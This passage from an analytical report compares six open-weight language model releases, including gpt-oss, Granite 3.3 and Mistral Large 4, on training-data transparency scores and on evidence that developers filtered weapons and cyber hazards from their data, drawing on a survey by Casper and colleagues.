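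Someone who used o3's score to judge gpt-oss would therefore conclude, correctly, that OpenAI had disclosed very little about its data. If they also concluded that OpenAI hadn't filtered out weapons knowledge, they would contradict the company's model card.

#### Tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI concluded from its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss that the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. Outside experts commented on the method, and the model card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it didn't. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also took part in testing.

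This is much more evidence than the other five developers offer about what someone could do with the downloaded weights. But it doesn't show that filtering kept the model below the threshold, because the model might not have been capable enough to reach it even without filtering.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that roughly halving some of the biology data had no substantial effect on the model's performance. Casper and colleagues cite this work as a case of ineffective filtering. That reading goes too far, because using less general biology data is different from removing weapons-related documents. The comparison didn't isolate the weapons filter, so that filter's own effect remains unknown.

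### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in about two months, using 4,000 Nvidia chips and text in more than 160 languages. Mistral planned to test the model with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities for about three weeks before releasing the weights. The weights were available by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

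This Mistral release has no Index score, because Mistral's score of 18 is for Medium 3. The European Open Source AI Index entry and the graded training data summary for Mistral Large 3 don't cover it either. The entry's model card link also mistakenly leads to a model from MiniMax, a different company.

In its release post, Mistral advertises "clear lineage from inception to release". Without a list of sources, readers can infer from this that Mistral knows where the model came from, but not what was in the training data. Mistral says its policy is to keep its datasets private.

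Mistral gives more detail about cyberattacks, reporting that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate among the open models it compared. Refusal rates don't measure the model's knowledge of cyberattacks. Large 4 also scored 51 percent on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software vulnerabilities. Mistral promotes the model for this work, so it is unlikely to have removed information about vulnerabilities from the training data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence.

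Outside organisations have tested these skills. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, compared the model with others at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. But a good result on that test is not evidence about the model's abilities with pathogens or chemical weapons. For those hazards, both the existence of a filter and its effect should be recorded as unknown.

### The six compared

| Release | Index score for this release | Can outsiders download the data? | What the developer says it filtered | Evidence of hazard filtering |
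|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ | 53 (BLOOMZ, 2023) | A large part | Low-quality pages; apparently pornography | None known |
| Llama 4 | 31 (2025) | No | Not disclosed in its Index report | Unknown |
| Olmo 3 | None | Yes | Spam, adult sites, low-quality pages | None known, but outsiders can search the data |
| Granite 3.3 | 95 (2025) | Public sources only | Pirated or malicious sites; hate, abuse and profanity; malware; low-quality pages | None for weapons; malware removal may count slightly for cyber |
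| gpt-oss | None | No | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | The developer's statement, with no measured effect |
| Mistral Large 4 | None | No | Unknown | Unknown |

In this table, developers that disclosed more about their training data were not more likely to report filtering it for hazards. IBM and AI2 disclosed the most and report no weapons filter, while OpenAI disclosed very little and reports one.

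Six hand-picked releases can't establish a correlation, positive or negative, between transparency scores and hazard filtering. Only three of them have an Index score of their own, and one of those scores comes from an edition with different questions. None of the three developers reports a weapons filter, so reported filtering doesn't vary among them. The apparent negative pattern depends entirely on gpt-oss, which was included here because it was likely to contradict the expected correlation.

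The cases show that a high transparency score and a reported weapons filter can each occur without the other. Granite 3.3 has a nearly perfect score but no reported weapons filter, while OpenAI reports a filter for gpt-oss but discloses very little else about its data.

### How many developers report hazard filtering?

Casper and colleagues came closest to a count. They ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a foundation model that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each. Then they read the models' technical reports and model cards for any mention of selecting training data for safety.

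| Length of the account | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 |

Six of the ten therefore mention it, but that count covers more than hazard filters. Casper and colleagues included any data selection for safety, and they note that some of the accounts concern later stages of training instead of pretraining. They didn't report how many developers targeted weapons knowledge. At least one did, for gpt-oss, and at most five could have, because one of the six accounts is for Granite, whose filter targets abuse and malware.

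The sample is also more than a year old and covers popular models, not a random selection. Only gpt-oss and Granite 3.3 are in both the sample and the six releases compared here. The survey's authors include Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and three members of the Index team, so the survey isn't entirely independent of either project.

Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators. Their text refers to five, but their table lists six. The developers of two of those six mention selecting data for safety. Of all sixteen models, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning.

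### How these cases can mislead

Developers tend to keep citing a good score after they have released newer models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises the company's top ranking on the Index beside claims about Granite models in general, without naming the version that the Index scored. IBM has since released Granite 4.2, in August 2026. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, writes that IBM documented its training data in more detail than most developers do, including a four-step filtering procedure. Granite 4.2 might well score highly too, but confirming that would require checking IBM's documentation against the Index's criteria.

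Old scores can also be unfair to a developer. If Mistral published a full account of Large 4's data tomorrow, its score of 18 for Medium 3 would remain on the Index's website until the next edition.

Toxicity filters are especially easy to mistake for hazard filters when a rater has already given credit for them. In 2024, Stanford CRFM gave IBM's Granite a point for data curation based on a disclosure that mentioned filtering for hate, abuse and profanity. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, Granite 3.3 has the longest account of data selection for safety. Ranking by length would put IBM above OpenAI, but OpenAI's one sentence about biosecurity is much stronger evidence of an attempt to remove weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues warn that their table isn't a scorecard and doesn't assess the substance of what developers wrote.

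A developer may have filtered its training data even if a survey found no mention of it. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety filtering in the documents they read for DeepSeek-R1, but the Index team found DeepSeek's account of its harmful-content filters for the same model, evidently in a different document. Taking the survey's "no mention" to mean "no filter" would be wrong for DeepSeek's harmful-content filtering. It could also be wrong for Meta's or Mistral's hazard filtering, which may be described in documents the survey didn't cover.
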